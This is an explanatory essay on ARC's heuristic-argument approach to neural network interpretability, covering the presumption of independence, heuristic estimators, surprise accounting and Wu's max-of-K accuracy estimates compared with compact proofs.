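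The grid alone can't guarantee anything about the late neuron. Some other neuron might be an "anti-curve detector" that responds to the same curves and cancels the early neuron's effect. A proof would have to check every other neuron to rule this out. Researchers normally assume no such neuron exists unless someone finds one, which seems reasonable. ARC wants to turn this habit into a precise method.

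The method rests on a rule that Christiano and colleagues call the presumption of independence. If nobody has pointed out a relationship between two quantities X and Y, one estimates the average of their product as the product of their averages:

E[XY] = E[X] · E[Y]

For two events, this means multiplying their probabilities. The exact formula has another term, the covariance, which is positive if X and Y tend to be high together and negative if one tends to be high when the other is low:

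E[XY] = E[X] · E[Y] + Cov(X, Y)

The presumption sets the covariance to zero until there is a reason to do otherwise, because someone who knows nothing about the relationship has no reason to guess that it is positive rather than negative. Christiano and colleagues credit the rule to the mathematician Terence Tao, who stated it in much the same form in 2012 and used it to explain why mathematicians believe certain conjectures.

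Twin primes, which are pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13, show how a heuristic argument works. A random number up to N is prime with probability about 1/ln N. If "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" are independent, both are true with probability 1/(ln N)², which gives about N/(ln N)² pairs up to N. This estimate grows without bound as N increases, so the argument predicts infinitely many twin primes. The independence assumption ignores some known relationships. For example, if x is a prime above 2, then x + 2 is odd, which doubles its chance of being prime. Together, the known corrections raise the estimate by about 30%.

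The same argument fails for pairs of primes that differ by 1. It again predicts infinitely many with probability 1, but one of any two consecutive numbers is even, so 2 and 3 are the only such pair. The probability accounts for bad luck but not for the risk that someone has overlooked a relationship. Such an estimate is defeasible, meaning that it is open to revision when someone points out new structure.

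Such a revision can take centuries of mathematics to find. Fermat's last theorem implies that a³ + b³ = c³ has no solutions in positive whole numbers. If cubes were scattered at random, there would be infinitely many solutions, though only about three with a and b up to a million. A search of that range finds none. Under the random model, this has a probability of about 5%, which is suspicious but not decisive. But a certain formula generates larger solutions from every solution, and every large solution comes from a smaller one in this way. Any solution would therefore belong to an infinite family that includes small ones. Since there are no small solutions, there are none at all, and the estimated probability of a solution drops from 1 to 0.

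Christiano and colleagues regard this equation as unusual. In 1769 Euler conjectured that a⁴ + b⁴ + c⁴ = d⁴ also has no solutions, but the random-scatter argument predicts infinitely many, very thinly spread. Noam Elkies disproved the conjecture in 1988. In the smallest solution, d is 422,481.

### A worked example with three bits

A small logical formula is enough to compare a proof with an estimate. Let a, b and c be independent bits, each true half the time. The formula (a OR b) AND (a OR c) is true in the four combinations where a is true, and in the one where a is false but b and c are both true. That makes five of the eight equally likely combinations, so the formula is true with probability 5/8, or 0.625.

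Now suppose the formula is too large to check every combination. Let X be 1 when (a OR b) is true and 0 otherwise, and define Y the same way for (a OR c). Each clause is false only when both its inputs are false, so E[X] and E[Y] are both 0.75. We want to find E[XY].

A prover given only these two probabilities can establish that the answer lies between 0.5 and 0.75. Each clause fails a quarter of the time, so both hold half the time if the failures never coincide, and three-quarters of the time if they always coincide. The range can't be narrower without more information, because other formulas with the same two probabilities reach both ends of it. For example, (a OR b) AND (a OR b) is true 75% of the time, and (a OR b) AND (NOT a OR c) is true 50% of the time.

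The presumption of independence gives a single number instead:

0.75 × 0.75 = 0.5625

This estimate would be exactly right for (a OR b) AND (c OR d), where the clauses share no variables. Here it is too low by 0.0625. The prover's lower bound of 0.5 is too low by twice as much, but it is guaranteed not to exceed the true value.

Suppose someone now points out that both clauses contain a. When a is true, both clauses are certain to be true. When a is false, each is true half the time. The probability of each clause is therefore 0.25 above its average in the first case and 0.25 below it in the second, and the two clauses always move together. Both cases are equally likely, so

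Cov(X, Y) = ½ × (0.25 × 0.25) + ½ × (−0.25 × −0.25) = 0.0625

Adding this to the default estimate gives 0.5625 + 0.0625 = 0.625, which is the true value.

A revision can also lower an estimate. In (a OR b) AND (NOT a OR c), any value of a that makes one clause more likely makes the other less likely. The covariance is −0.0625, so the estimate falls from 0.5625 to 0.5, which is again correct.

The prover's range remains true when someone notices the shared input, although the prover can then prove a narrower range. The estimator has to replace 0.5625, but it was still a sensible answer given only the two probabilities.

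The revised estimate also relies on a presumption of independence, namely that the clauses are independent once the value of a is fixed. This follows Tao's version of the rule, in which we account for a known source of correlation and then treat whatever remains as independent. The presumption holds in the three-bit example because b and c are independent by definition. In a real network, someone might find another source of correlation, and the estimate would change again.

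### From three bits to a network

A neural network is a long chain of additions, multiplications and simple non-linear steps, so one can apply the same reasoning at every step. Mark Xu, who co-wrote the 2022 paper, describes the simplest version, called mean propagation, in an interview with Filan. One starts with the average value of each input and works towards the output, adding the averages wherever the network adds two quantities and multiplying them wherever it multiplies. For the three-bit formula, input averages of 0.5 give 0.75 for each clause and 0.5625 for the whole formula.

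Xu expects mean propagation to work quite well on networks with random weights, where there is no reason for correlations to be mostly positive or mostly negative. But it fails on something as simple as a square. Suppose a quantity is equally likely to be +1 or −1, so its average is 0. Mean propagation treats the quantity as independent of itself and estimates the average of its square as 0 × 0 = 0, although the square is always 1.

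Christiano and colleagues show a similar failure in a small circuit. The last gate outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1, and each input is supposed to be 1 with probability 3/8. Treating the inputs as independent puts the probability that the gate outputs 1 at (3/8 × 5/8) + (5/8 × 3/8) = 30/64, or about 47%. The true probability is 25%, because the two inputs depend on some of the same bits and so agree much more often than independent inputs would.

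Covariance propagation corrects errors of this kind by carrying the covariances forward along with the averages. This can be exact when a layer multiplies its inputs by a matrix of weights W. If the inputs have averages μ and covariance matrix Σ, the outputs have averages Wμ and covariance matrix WΣWᵀ. At a non-linear step, the new covariances can depend on how three or more quantities vary together, so one has to approximate them or track these higher-order relationships too.

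In the three-bit formula, covariance propagation finds the connection between the OR gates without being told about it. Both gates read a, so their covariance of 0.0625 appears in the table once the method has processed them, and the method then uses it for the AND gate. For a large network, the table takes a lot of computation, since a layer of 1,000 neurons has 499,500 pairs and many more groups of three. Understanding the network can reduce this work by showing which correlations matter. Xu describes a heuristic argument as a list of the places where the presumption of independence fails, which lets the method track those correlations and treat the rest as zero.

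### What a heuristic estimator should do

The examples so far depend on human judgement about which relationships to include and how to combine them. Christiano and colleagues want to replace that judgement with a fixed procedure, in the way that a proof checker replaces judgement about whether a proof is valid. They call the procedure a heuristic estimator. It is an efficient program that takes the definition of a quantity Y and a set of heuristic arguments π, and returns a best guess at Y. Later work, including *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024), uses the letter G for the estimator, so its guess is

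G(Y | π)

In the three-bit example, G(XY) with no arguments is 0.5625. If π points out the shared input, G(XY | π) is 0.625.

A proof checker takes a statement and a proposed proof, and if the proof is invalid, its output doesn't indicate whether the statement is true. A heuristic estimator always outputs a number, even when given no arguments. One valid proof is enough to settle a question, but the estimator must be able to take account of several arguments at once, because one may support a high estimate and another a low one.

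Christiano and colleagues ask for six properties:

- The estimate of a known constant is that constant: G(c | π) = c.
- Estimates add up as averages do: G(aX + bY | π) = a·G(X | π) + b·G(Y | π), for constants a and b.
- Heuristic arguments can do whatever proofs can. If someone proves that Y is at least 0, there is a matching heuristic argument that keeps the estimate at 0 or above, whatever other arguments the estimator receives.
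- Irrelevant arguments make no difference.
- The order of the arguments makes no difference, and neither does repeating one.
- If no argument gives a reason to think X and Y are related, then G(XY | π) = G(X | π) · G(Y | π).

These conditions rule out some shortcuts, such as taking the midpoint of the proven range. In the three-bit example, the midpoint of 0.5 and 0.75 is 0.625, which is the right answer only by luck. The midpoint is also 0.625 for (a OR b) AND (c OR d), where the right answer is 0.5625.

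The shortcut also breaks the rule that the estimate of a sum should equal the sum of the estimates. Let A and B be two numbers that are each either 0 or 1, with definitions so complicated that nobody can prove anything more about them. Exactly one of the products AB, A(1 − B), (1 − A)B and (1 − A)(1 − B) equals 1, so the four estimates should add up to 1. But the proven bounds on each product are 0 and 1, so each midpoint is ½ and the estimates add up to 2. Under the presumption of independence, each estimate is ¼ and the total is 1.

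Christiano and colleagues don't require a valid argument to always bring the estimate closer to the truth, because no estimator could meet that requirement. Suppose A, B and C are each +1 or −1, and the default estimate of their sum is 0. Someone then proves that A is +1, so the estimate rises to 1. If B and C are both −1, the true sum is −1, and a correct argument has moved the estimate further from the truth. Someone who wanted to mislead the estimator could look for arguments like this one and present only those. Whether people can rely on an estimate that others can manipulate in this way is a separate problem, and the later paper on iterated expectations adds a condition on the estimator's errors.

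In 2022 Christiano and colleagues knew of no estimator with all six properties. Their best attempt, an extension of covariance propagation, sometimes returned probabilities below 0 or above 1. They could state two of the properties only informally, since nobody had defined when an argument is irrelevant or when it gives a reason to think two quantities are related. This is a disadvantage compared with proof, because a short program can check a proof, but there is no agreed program for calculating the estimate that a set of heuristic arguments supports. People can still make estimates by hand for a particular network, as in the three-bit example, but others have to trust their choices.

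### Surprise accounting

Even a perfect estimator would not tell its users when they had found enough structure. The first estimate for the three-bit formula looked just as complete as the second. ARC has a way of scoring explanations, called surprise accounting, that is meant to help with this. It asks how surprising a fact about a network remains once someone has an explanation for it, and charges the explanation for its own complexity:

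total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise given the explanation

Both parts of the total are measured in bits, and a lower total means a better explanation. An event with probability p has a surprise of log₂(1/p) bits, so a fair coin landing heads has a surprise of 1 bit, and ten heads in a row have a surprise of 10 bits. The first part counts the choices that had to come out a particular way for the explanation to work.

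ARC demonstrates this on a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates. Its eight true-or-false inputs feed both a top half and a bottom half. Each half uses seven AND or OR gates to reduce the eight signals to one, with NOT gates scattered among them. A final gate combines the two results. The wiring looks random, but the circuit outputs TRUE for all 2⁸ = 256 possible inputs.

With no explanation, each of the 256 outputs could as easily have been FALSE. The absent explanation contributes 0 bits of surprise and each output contributes 1 bit, for a total of 256 bits.

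First, the final gate is an OR. It could have been an AND, so this observation adds 1 bit. If the two signals reaching an OR gate are independent and fair, the gate outputs TRUE three-quarters of the time. Each TRUE output then has a surprise of log₂(1/0.75), or about 0.415 bits, which makes 106.25 bits over 256 inputs and 107.25 bits in total.

The NOT gates also follow a pattern. Each signal entering a gate in the top half has a counterpart in the bottom half. In the first layer, exactly one of the two always passes through a NOT gate, so the signals are opposites, with a correlation of −1. In every later layer, either both pass through a NOT gate or neither does. Recording "different" or "same" for each of the 15 pairs takes 15 bits, which brings the explanation to 16 bits.

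Two matching gates preserve the anticorrelation if one is AND and the other is OR, and on average remove it if both are the same type. Nobody has yet noticed a pattern in the gate types, so the default is to assume that each case happens half the time. The correlation therefore halves at each layer, from −1 to −0.5, −0.25 and finally −0.125 at the last OR gate.

An OR gate outputs FALSE only when both inputs are false. Independent inputs would both be false 25% of the time, and the negative correlation reduces this to 21.875%. The circuit should therefore output TRUE 78.125% of the time, which leaves 91.17 bits of surprise. Adding the 16 bits for the explanation gives a total of 107.17 bits. The new observation added 15 bits to the explanation and removed only slightly more than that from the surprise, so on its own it hardly improves the explanation.

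The explanation becomes valuable with the last pattern. Wherever the top half has an AND gate, the bottom half has an OR gate, and vice versa. This adds 7 bits, one for each pair of gates. By De Morgan's laws, NOT (p AND q) is the same as (NOT p) OR (NOT q), so swapping the gate types and reversing the inputs reverses the output. The bottom half therefore always gives the opposite of the top half. One of the two must be true, so the final OR gate always outputs TRUE. Nothing about the output remains surprising, and the total is 23 bits.

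| What the explanation includes | Cost of explanation (bits) | Surprise remaining (bits) | Total (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| Final OR gate | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Final OR gate and NOT pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| All of the above and AND/OR pattern | 23 | 0 | 23 |

The number of bits needed to state the explanation corresponds to the length of a proof, and the remaining surprise corresponds to how far the proof's bound is from the true value. Gross and colleagues had to report length and tightness separately, and it is hard to say how much extra length a tighter bound is worth. Surprise accounting measures both in bits, so they can be added. It can also measure how much a partial explanation helps. Knowing that the final gate is an OR removes more than half of the surprise, even though it proves nothing about how often the circuit outputs TRUE, since both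 of the gate's inputs might always be false.

In this case the best explanation is also a proof, but in other cases it may not be. For a circuit that computes a cryptographic hash function, ARC expects the best available explanation to treat the output as random.

### Knowing when to stop looking

The score can also indicate whether there is more structure to find. ARC compares the total surprise with the amount of optimisation used to produce the behaviour. ARC built the example circuit by choosing the gates in the top half at random, copying them into the bottom half with everything reversed, and joining the halves with an OR gate. The 23 bits count the choices this construction forced: 15 for the NOT pattern, 7 for the gate types and 1 for the final OR. Random choices would all have been right about once in 8 million attempts. The explanation accounts for all the design in the circuit,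 so there is no reason to expect a better one, barring a fluke.

If the explanation had stopped at 107 bits, the gap between 107 and 23 would have shown that something was missing. But this test requires knowing how much optimisation took place, which is easy to work out for a circuit built with a simple recipe and much harder for a network that gradient descent has adjusted over many steps.

Surprise accounting also answers the old interpretability question of whether a lookup table can count as an explanation. A table of all 256 outputs of the circuit takes 256 bits to specify and leaves no surprise. That total is the same as with no explanation and much worse than 23, so the table is a poor explanation of this circuit. But if a network has memorised 256 unrelated yes-or-no facts, there may be no pattern to find and nothing that scores better than the table. ARC would then accept the table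 as good enough.

Statisticians use a similar score, the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), to choose between models of a dataset. For a model with k adjustable parameters, n data points and a best-fit likelihood of L,

BIC = k ln n − 2 ln L

The first term grows with the number of parameters, and the second measures how badly the model predicts the data. Halving the BIC and converting it to bits gives (k/2) log₂ n + log₂(1/L), whose second term is the surprise of the data given the model.

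The two scores have different uses. Given the circuit's 256 outputs as data, a statistician would choose the simplest model that fits, "always TRUE". That model predicts every output but doesn't explain why this arrangement of gates always gives TRUE. Someone using surprise accounting takes the circuit as fixed and looks for the reason in its parts.

The scheme makes most sense if surprising facts generally have explanations. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* calls this the no-coincidence principle, under which every mathematical expression has a heuristic argument that adequately explains it to the estimator. Xu, speaking to Filan, gives a more quantitative version, in which the explanation should be roughly no longer than the phenomenon.

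He finds the absence of solutions to a³ + b³ = c³ an awkward case. The only heuristic argument he knows for it is essentially the full proof, which is long. But the expected number of solutions under the naive estimate is so small that finding none is only mildly surprising until one has checked very large numbers. By then, he thinks, the surprise is just about large enough to justify an explanation of that length. He isn't sure whether this counts for or against the conjecture.

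The circuit example also begins with a fact that someone has checked on every input. People who want to know whether a large network ever does something catastrophic have no such fact. They can look for an explanation that makes the network's behaviour on a sample of inputs unsurprising, and then see what it implies about other inputs. The reliability of those implications is limited by how much of the network's structure they have found.

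ARC hopes to automate the search. It would start with a generic explanation that has many adjustable parameters, like the "same" and "different" labels in the circuit, and use gradient descent to find the values that minimise total surprise. It expects to have to do this while the network is training, so that the explanation can account for how each part of the network arose, including any hidden trigger someone planted. ARC would then use the finished explanation to estimate the properties people care about.

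ARC has since changed some of this plan. *AlgZoo*, its 2026 collection of very small networks for testing explanations, still uses surprise accounting to judge whether someone fully understands a model. For practical purposes, though, it treats an explanation as a mechanistic estimate of the model's loss, the error that training tries to reduce, and scores the estimate by its mean squared error. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a personal account by an ARC researcher, keeps the idea of watching for structure as training adds it. An estimator would use that structure as advice when predicting how the model behaves on a given distribution of inputs.

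## Why estimated errors come closer to the truth than proven bounds

Anyone proving a bound on a network's accuracy has to assume the worst case for the network's error terms, and this worst case gets further from the best guess as the number of errors grows. A proven bound can therefore be far below the network's true accuracy even when the person who proved it understands the network fairly well.

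### Adding up a hundred small errors

Suppose that in a simplified account of a network, the right answer wins by a margin of 5. The account leaves out 100 small effects, each of which changes the margin by 0.1 in an unknown direction. If all 100 work against the right answer, they lower the margin by 10, and the network answers incorrectly. Someone who knows only the sizes of the effects can't rule this out, and so can't prove that the network answers correctly.

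Now suppose that each effect is equally likely to help or harm, independently of the others. Variances of independent quantities add, so the total has a variance of 100 × 0.1² = 1 and a typical size of about 1. At least 75 of the 100 effects would have to be harmful to use up the margin. The probability of that is about 3 in 10 million, the same as getting at least 75 heads in 100 coin tosses.

Most of this argument is already a proof. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard theorem about sums of independent quantities with a limited range, says that the chance of the total falling at least t below its average is no more than exp(−2t²/R), where R is the sum of the squared ranges. Each effect here has a range of 0.2, from −0.1 to 0.1, so the limit is

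exp(−2 × 5² / (100 × 0.2²)) = exp(−12.5) ≈ 4 in a million

This is about 13 times the exact chance, but it would satisfy most people. The only unproved step is the assumption that the signs are independent and fair.

The result depends heavily on that assumption. If we know only that no two effects are correlated, the variance is still 1, but the chance of losing the whole margin could be as high as 1 in 26. If every pair of effects had even a slight correlation of 0.05, the variance would be 1 + 99 × 0.05 = 5.95 and the typical total about 2.4. Assuming that the total still followed a bell curve, the margin would fail about 2% of the time, or roughly 70,000 times as often. An estimator that is nearly right about the usual size of an error can therefore still be badly wrong about how often it causes a failure.

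When n effects of equal size are added together, the worst-case total grows in proportion to n and the typical total in proportion to √n. For 10,000 effects of size 0.1, the worst-case total is 1,000 and the typical total is 10.

The meaning of a failure probability also depends on where the randomness comes from. When errors change sign from one input to the next, "3 in 10 million" can mean the share of inputs on which the network fails. Other errors come from the weights and have signs that training has already fixed for every input, so a probability can only describe someone's uncertainty about those signs.

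### Noise in the weights of the max-of-4 model

Gross and colleagues met this problem in their low-rank proofs, where they had to bound the effect of the QK table's minor patterns without multiplying out the four matrices that produce the table. They separated out the strongest one or two patterns in each matrix and calculated their contribution. This left a product of four remainders that look like random noise.

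Softmax depends only on differences between scores, so the proof needs a limit on how far the noise can push apart two scores in the same row. In the model studied most closely, the true maximum is just under 1.85, measured before the model divides the scores by √32. On that scale, increasing a number by one raises its score by about 7, which becomes the step of 1.24 in the attention scores after the division. The noise therefore amounts to at most about a quarter of a step, so it rarely affects which number gets the most attention.

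The limits that Gross and colleagues could prove depended heavily on how much of the multiplication they carried out first.

| How they limited the noise | Largest difference | Steps of one number |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply all four remainders and look | 1.85 | 0.3 |
| Multiply some of them, then use the row-difference method | 5.67 | 0.8 |
| Largest singular value of the finished product | 10.7 | 1.5 |
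| Largest singular value of each remainder, multiplied together | 43 | 6 |
| Row-difference method on each remainder in turn | 97 | 14 |
| Frobenius norm of each remainder, multiplied together | 2,732 | 390 |

The last bound is useless because the numbers only run from 0 to 63. It allows noise to outweigh the entire pattern that makes the model work.

A matrix's largest singular value is the most it can stretch any vector. If one matrix can stretch a vector by at most 4 and the next by at most 1.4, the two together can stretch it by at most 5.6. They reach 5.6 only if the first matrix maps the direction it stretches most to the direction the second stretches most. Multiplying the separate limits of four matrices assumes that this happens between each matrix and the next. With noise in 32 dimensions, this is very unlikely, but a prover can't rule it out without multiplying some of the matrices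 together.

The effect is clearest in the Frobenius norm, which is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The four remainders have norms of roughly 10, 4, 4 and 10. Multiplying the unrounded norms gives a proven limit of 1,932 on the norm of the remainders' product. The actual norm is only about 12, so the limit is about 160 times too high.

The presumption of independence gives a much better answer from the same four norms. If the remainders point in unrelated directions, then on average only 1/32 of the squared size survives each join, because the internal vectors have 32 entries. With three joins, the estimated norm is

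1,932 / √(32³) ≈ 10.7

This estimate is about 10% below the true value. It takes one line of arithmetic and uses the same information as the proof, plus the assumption that there are no correlations.

The loose limits greatly lowered the accuracy that Gross and colleagues could certify. With the same model and the same understanding of how it works, they could certify 63.5% when they used the row-difference method on partly multiplied matrices, but only 29.3% when they applied it to each matrix in turn.

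A computer could simply have multiplied the matrices, which takes almost no time for a model this small. Filan raised this objection in his interview with Gross. Gross agreed that the multiplication would be practical even in large networks, but said that non-linear steps between the matrices make the problem much harder. A prover then has to consider every way those steps might interact, which can take about as much work as running the network on every input. The max-of-4 model has no such steps between these four matrices, but ordinary networks have them in every layer.

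Loose bounds also compound, so a bound that is three times too large at each step is about 59,000 times too large after ten. Gross and colleagues suspect that in many networks there is no short, understandable reason why noise does not build up from layer to layer. If so, better interpretability would not remove the problem, because there would be no such reason to find.

### Wu's estimate, step by step

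Wu built a heuristic explanation of a max-of-K model in January 2024. He estimated the soft accuracy (the average probability assigned to the right answer) of a model of width 32 that takes ten different numbers from 1 to 64.

His method passes approximate distributions through the model. It divides the possible values of each quantity into ten equally likely bins and stores the average of each bin. To combine two quantities, it assumes they are independent, computes a result for each of the 100 pairs of bin averages, sorts the results and groups them into ten new bins. With two bins instead of ten, adding a quantity stored as (1, 3) to one stored as (0, 10) gives the sums 1, 3, 11 and 13, which the method stores as (2, 12). With a single bin, the method reduces to mean propagation.

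The calculation handles each possible right answer separately. Suppose the largest number is 40. Wu first fixes the last number in the sequence and looks up attention scores in tables he has multiplied out in advance. This gives him the score distributions for the 40 and for a randomly chosen smaller number, which he treats as exact apart from the binning.

Next come the attention weights. Let X be the exponential of the 40's score, and let Y₁ to Y₉ be the same for the nine other numbers. The 40's share of the attention is

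X / (X + Y₁ + … + Y₉)

Here Wu presumes independence for the first time, treating X and the nine Y's as independent. They aren't quite independent, because the numbers in a sequence can't repeat, so each one slightly limits the others. He then averages the results over all possible last numbers.

He splits each of the 64 logits into four terms: the contribution of attention to the 40, the contribution of attention to the other nine numbers, the direct path, and a constant for the last position. He treats these as independent too, although the attention weights must add up to 1, so more attention to the 40 means less for the rest. He also assumes that the attention each of the nine smaller numbers gets is unrelated to what the model copies from it.

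This last assumption treats two related facts as unrelated. In a near-tie such as 39 against 40, the 39 gets more attention than any other smaller number, and it is also the number that raises the logit for 39. Ignoring this connection makes the wrong answer look weaker than it is, which should raise the estimate.

Finally, Wu converts the logits to probabilities, again treating them as independent, and averages the probability on 40. He repeats this for every possible largest number and weights each result by how often that number is the largest, which he can calculate exactly. For example, 64 is the largest number in 10 out of 64 sequences.

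The whole estimate takes about 3 seconds on his computer. If n is the range of numbers, k the length of the sequence and b the number of bins, the computation grows as

n³ + n² log k · b² log b

The n³ term comes from multiplying the matrices, and Wu gets it by assuming that the model's width grows with n. Gross and colleagues keep the width d separate and would write the same work as v²d, a term that also appears in their sub-cubic proofs. ARC describes Wu's explanation as roughly mirroring the cubic proof. The explanation does follow similar reasoning, but the compute it needs grows more like that of a sub-cubic proof.

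### How close the estimate came

On the trained model, Wu's method estimated a soft accuracy of 0.99992. The true figure was 0.99990.

This match is less impressive than it looks, because a guess of 100% made without examining the model would have been off by only 0.0001. The method estimated an error rate of 0.00008 and the true rate was 0.00010, so the estimate was too low by about a fifth. One good match could also be luck. In *AlgZoo*, ARC recommends averaging over several training runs or, with less compute, over copies of one model with enough noise added to the weights to change its accuracy noticeably.

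Wu had already run a test of the second kind. He made 100 copies of his model, added random noise to every weight, and measured each copy's soft accuracy on 10,000 inputs. His estimates were about 2.5 percentage points too high on average. He says he is somewhat satisfied, and points out that the method has few settings to adjust and that he didn't use its results to decide how to change it. This makes it unlikely that he tuned the method to fit.

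The average error was 2.5 points, but some estimates may have missed by more, and some may have been too low. If the neglected effects were independent and unbiased, overestimates and underestimates should roughly balance. Estimates that are mostly too high or mostly too low across 100 copies suggest that the method is missing some structure, although all the copies came from one original and probably share its quirks.

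Near-ties are one possible source of the error. The bins are another, because Wu found on five noisy copies that using more bins consistently lowered the estimate. A bin average can hide rare failures. Suppose that in the worst tenth of cases, the right answer usually leads by 10, but in one in ten of those cases it trails by 5. The average lead for the bin is 8.5, so the model appears safe throughout, although it fails on 1% of inputs. Wu doesn't say how much of the error either problem explains.

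Wu also leaves open whether his explanation is good by ARC's own standard. Surprise accounting would allow it about one bit for each of the model's roughly 8,500 weights. He had not done the full accounting, but he strongly suspected that his argument exceeded this budget. His estimate can be close to the truth even if the explanation is not compact enough to count as full understanding. Christiano and colleagues' definition also requires separating the general estimator from the argument about this particular model, which Wu had not done.

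### Comparing it with the cubic proof

ARC says that Wu studied the same model as Gross and colleagues, and that his estimates are much closer to the true accuracy than their bounds. The models have the same design, but comparing his error of 0.002 percentage points with the cubic proof's shortfall of 4.6 percentage points on four numbers mixes two different properties.

The results of Gross and colleagues for ten numbers are a closer match, and they make the proofs look worse.

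| Method | Inputs | Score | True value | Result | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cubic proof | 4 numbers, repeats allowed | Accuracy | 0.9992 | 0.9531 | −4.6 |
| Cubic proof | 10 numbers, repeats allowed | Accuracy | 0.9988 | 0.914 | −8.5 |
| Sub-cubic proof | 10 numbers, repeats allowed | Accuracy | 0.9988 | 0.674 | −32.5 |
| Wu's estimate, trained model | 10 different numbers | Soft accuracy | 0.99990 | 0.99992 | +0.002 |
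| Wu's estimate, 100 noisy copies | 10 different numbers | Soft accuracy | Varies | Varies | +2.5 on average |

Even here the tasks differ in important ways. A model that gives the right answer a probability of 60% on every input has an accuracy of 100% but a soft accuracy of 60%. The two scores are close when a model is confident and correct, as the trained models are, but adding noise to the weights can widen the gap between them.

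Wu's inputs are easier because they contain no repeated numbers. In the four-number models, each number gets about 3.4 times the attention of the number just below it. If a ten-number model behaved the same way and no number could repeat, the largest would always get at least 71% of the attention. With repeats, nine copies of the number just below it could cut its share to 28%. About half of all random ten-number sequences contain a repeat, and the cubic proof has to cover all of them, although few lower the share nearly that far.

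The table supports only a rough conclusion, because a proper test would run both methods on the same noisy copies, with the same inputs and the same score. The estimate missed by a few points on noisy copies, while the proofs fell short by 8 to 33 points on models without added noise. Differences between the tasks probably don't explain the whole gap, especially since noise in the weights would give a prover larger errors to bound.

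It also matters whether an error is too high or too low. Wu's estimates were too high, both on the trained model and on average across the noisy copies, whereas a valid lower bound can't exceed the true value. If somebody needs a model to score at least 95% and it really scores 93.5%, a proven lower bound of 91.4% wouldn't settle whether the model qualifies, but an estimate of 96% would wrongly suggest that it does.

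### What a loose bound measures

Gross and colleagues argue that loose bounds are partly useful because they point to gaps in someone's understanding of the network, and they expect bounds to improve as interpretability does. In his talk, Gross says more bluntly that someone who fails to shorten a proof lacks mechanistic understanding, and that most existing work glosses over small noise.

This seems right about the OV circuit, the part that was hard both to shorten and to explain. It is less convincing about the noise in the QK table. Gross told Filan he thinks that replacing the table with its main pattern improves the model. The noise does nothing useful, yet having to bound it makes the proof much worse. In his slides, Gross asks whether anyone even wants an explanation of the noise.

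ARC and Gross disagree about what counts as understanding. The explanation behind the estimate of 10.7 for the norm of the noise is just that the four remainders are unrelated. ARC would accept this explanation until someone found a pattern linking them. Gross requires an explanation to support a bound that one can check with little computation, and this one doesn't. ARC's position is stronger in the max-of-4 model, because anyone can multiply the matrices and see that the noise is small. But in a network where nobody can do an equivalent check, a loose bound at least shows where there could be an undetected harmful pattern, which an estimate doesn't.

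Another possible response is to change the network. Gross was advising projects that fine-tune networks to suppress useless noise. He expects more trouble from noise that one part of a network causes while doing useful work for another, since deleting it would do damage. For example, random vectors in many dimensions are nearly always close to perpendicular, so they hardly interfere with one another, but confirming this for 50,000 vectors would require checking about 1.25 billion pairs. Gross suggests arranging the vectors systematically, so that a general argument limits all the overlaps at once. A proof obtained this way applies to the altered network, so people would have to deploy that one. In March 2025, Gross said that he had not yet met a fundamental obstacle to scaling proofs up.

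### Using random inputs inside a proof

A prover doesn't always have to assume the worst case. The researchers defined the max-of-K task so that the numbers in a sequence are independent, and a proof can make full use of this.

Suppose the largest number in a ten-number sequence is 40, which appears once, before the last position, and the other nine numbers are drawn independently and uniformly from 0 to 39. Suppose also that the model has the average attention and copying strengths of the four-number models, and that the wrong answer it might give is 39. We can ignore the softmax denominator because it is positive and doesn't affect which answer scores higher. Attention to the 40 then raises the score of 40 relative to 39 by 22, and attention to each 39 lowers it by 22/3.44, or about 6.4. If we leave out all smaller effects, the model fails when the sequence contains at least four 39s.

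The cubic proof handles this group badly. It tests a sequence with 39 in all eight remaining positions before the last, and the model fails. The proof then has to discard every sequence with a 39 in any of those eight positions, about 18% of the group.

A Chernoff bound, a standard tool in probability theory, does much better. Let S be the total push towards 39, so that the model fails when S is above 0. For any positive number λ, the quantity exp(λS) is above 1 whenever the model fails and is never negative, so the chance of failure is at most its average. Because the nine numbers are independent, that average is a product of nine identical factors:

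P(failure) ≤ exp(−22λ) × (39/40 + exp(6.4λ)/40)⁹

Setting λ to 0.5 gives a limit of about 0.11%. The exact chance, counting sequences with at least four 39s, is about 0.0045%, so the limit is still about 24 times too high. But it leaves only about 0.1% of the group uncertified, compared with 18% for the cubic proof. Every positive λ gives a valid limit, so a prover can use any method to search for a good value of λ.

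A complete proof would also need bounds on the direct path, the effects of position and every other wrong answer. It can add up the chances of failure for the different wrong answers, since the chance of at least one failure is never more than their sum. The approach suits long sequences best, because a few unlucky numbers matter less among many.

This recovers much of the advantage of typical-case reasoning while keeping the guarantee. But it works only for randomness that is part of the property. The numbers in this task are independent by definition, but words in a sentence depend on one another, and a prover would need an exact description of how they do. It also doesn't reduce errors that come from the weights, because the weights are the same for every input and averaging over inputs can't make those errors cancel.

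For the weights, people can introduce the randomness themselves. Filan suggested to Gross that one could calculate a random sample of the entries in the noise product and check that they are small. This requires no assumption about how training produced the weights, because the randomness comes from the choice of entries. But it gives a weaker result than a proof. If 50 randomly chosen entries out of the product's 4,096 were all small, one could conclude with 95% confidence only that at most about 6% of the rest are large.

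Gross liked the idea and said he had been looking for someone to work on it with him. He thinks it looks a lot like what ARC is doing. In his own view of heuristic arguments, which he stresses is not ARC's, one could prove things about the structured parts of a network and use sampling or a default assumption of randomness for the rest. The paper on compact proofs similarly ends by suggesting that future work might deal with compounding noise by replacing worst-case ablations with heuristic guarantees about the typical case.

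## Whether an estimate that can be wrong can serve as an assurance

An estimate of a network's accuracy can be too high, as Wu's were on average for his noisy models, whereas a proven lower bound can be off only by being too low. An estimate also depends on which arguments people give the estimator, and they may not choose those arguments fairly.

*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators*, by Paul Christiano, Jacob Hilton and three colleagues, illustrates this with a simple example, the sum of the sixth digits after the decimal point of √101, √102, and so on up to √120. Someone who hasn't calculated any of the twenty digits would guess 4.5 for each, the average of 0 to 9, for a total of 90. A proof that the digit for √101 is 5 raises the estimate to 90.5. With proofs for all twenty digits, the estimate equals the true sum, 78.

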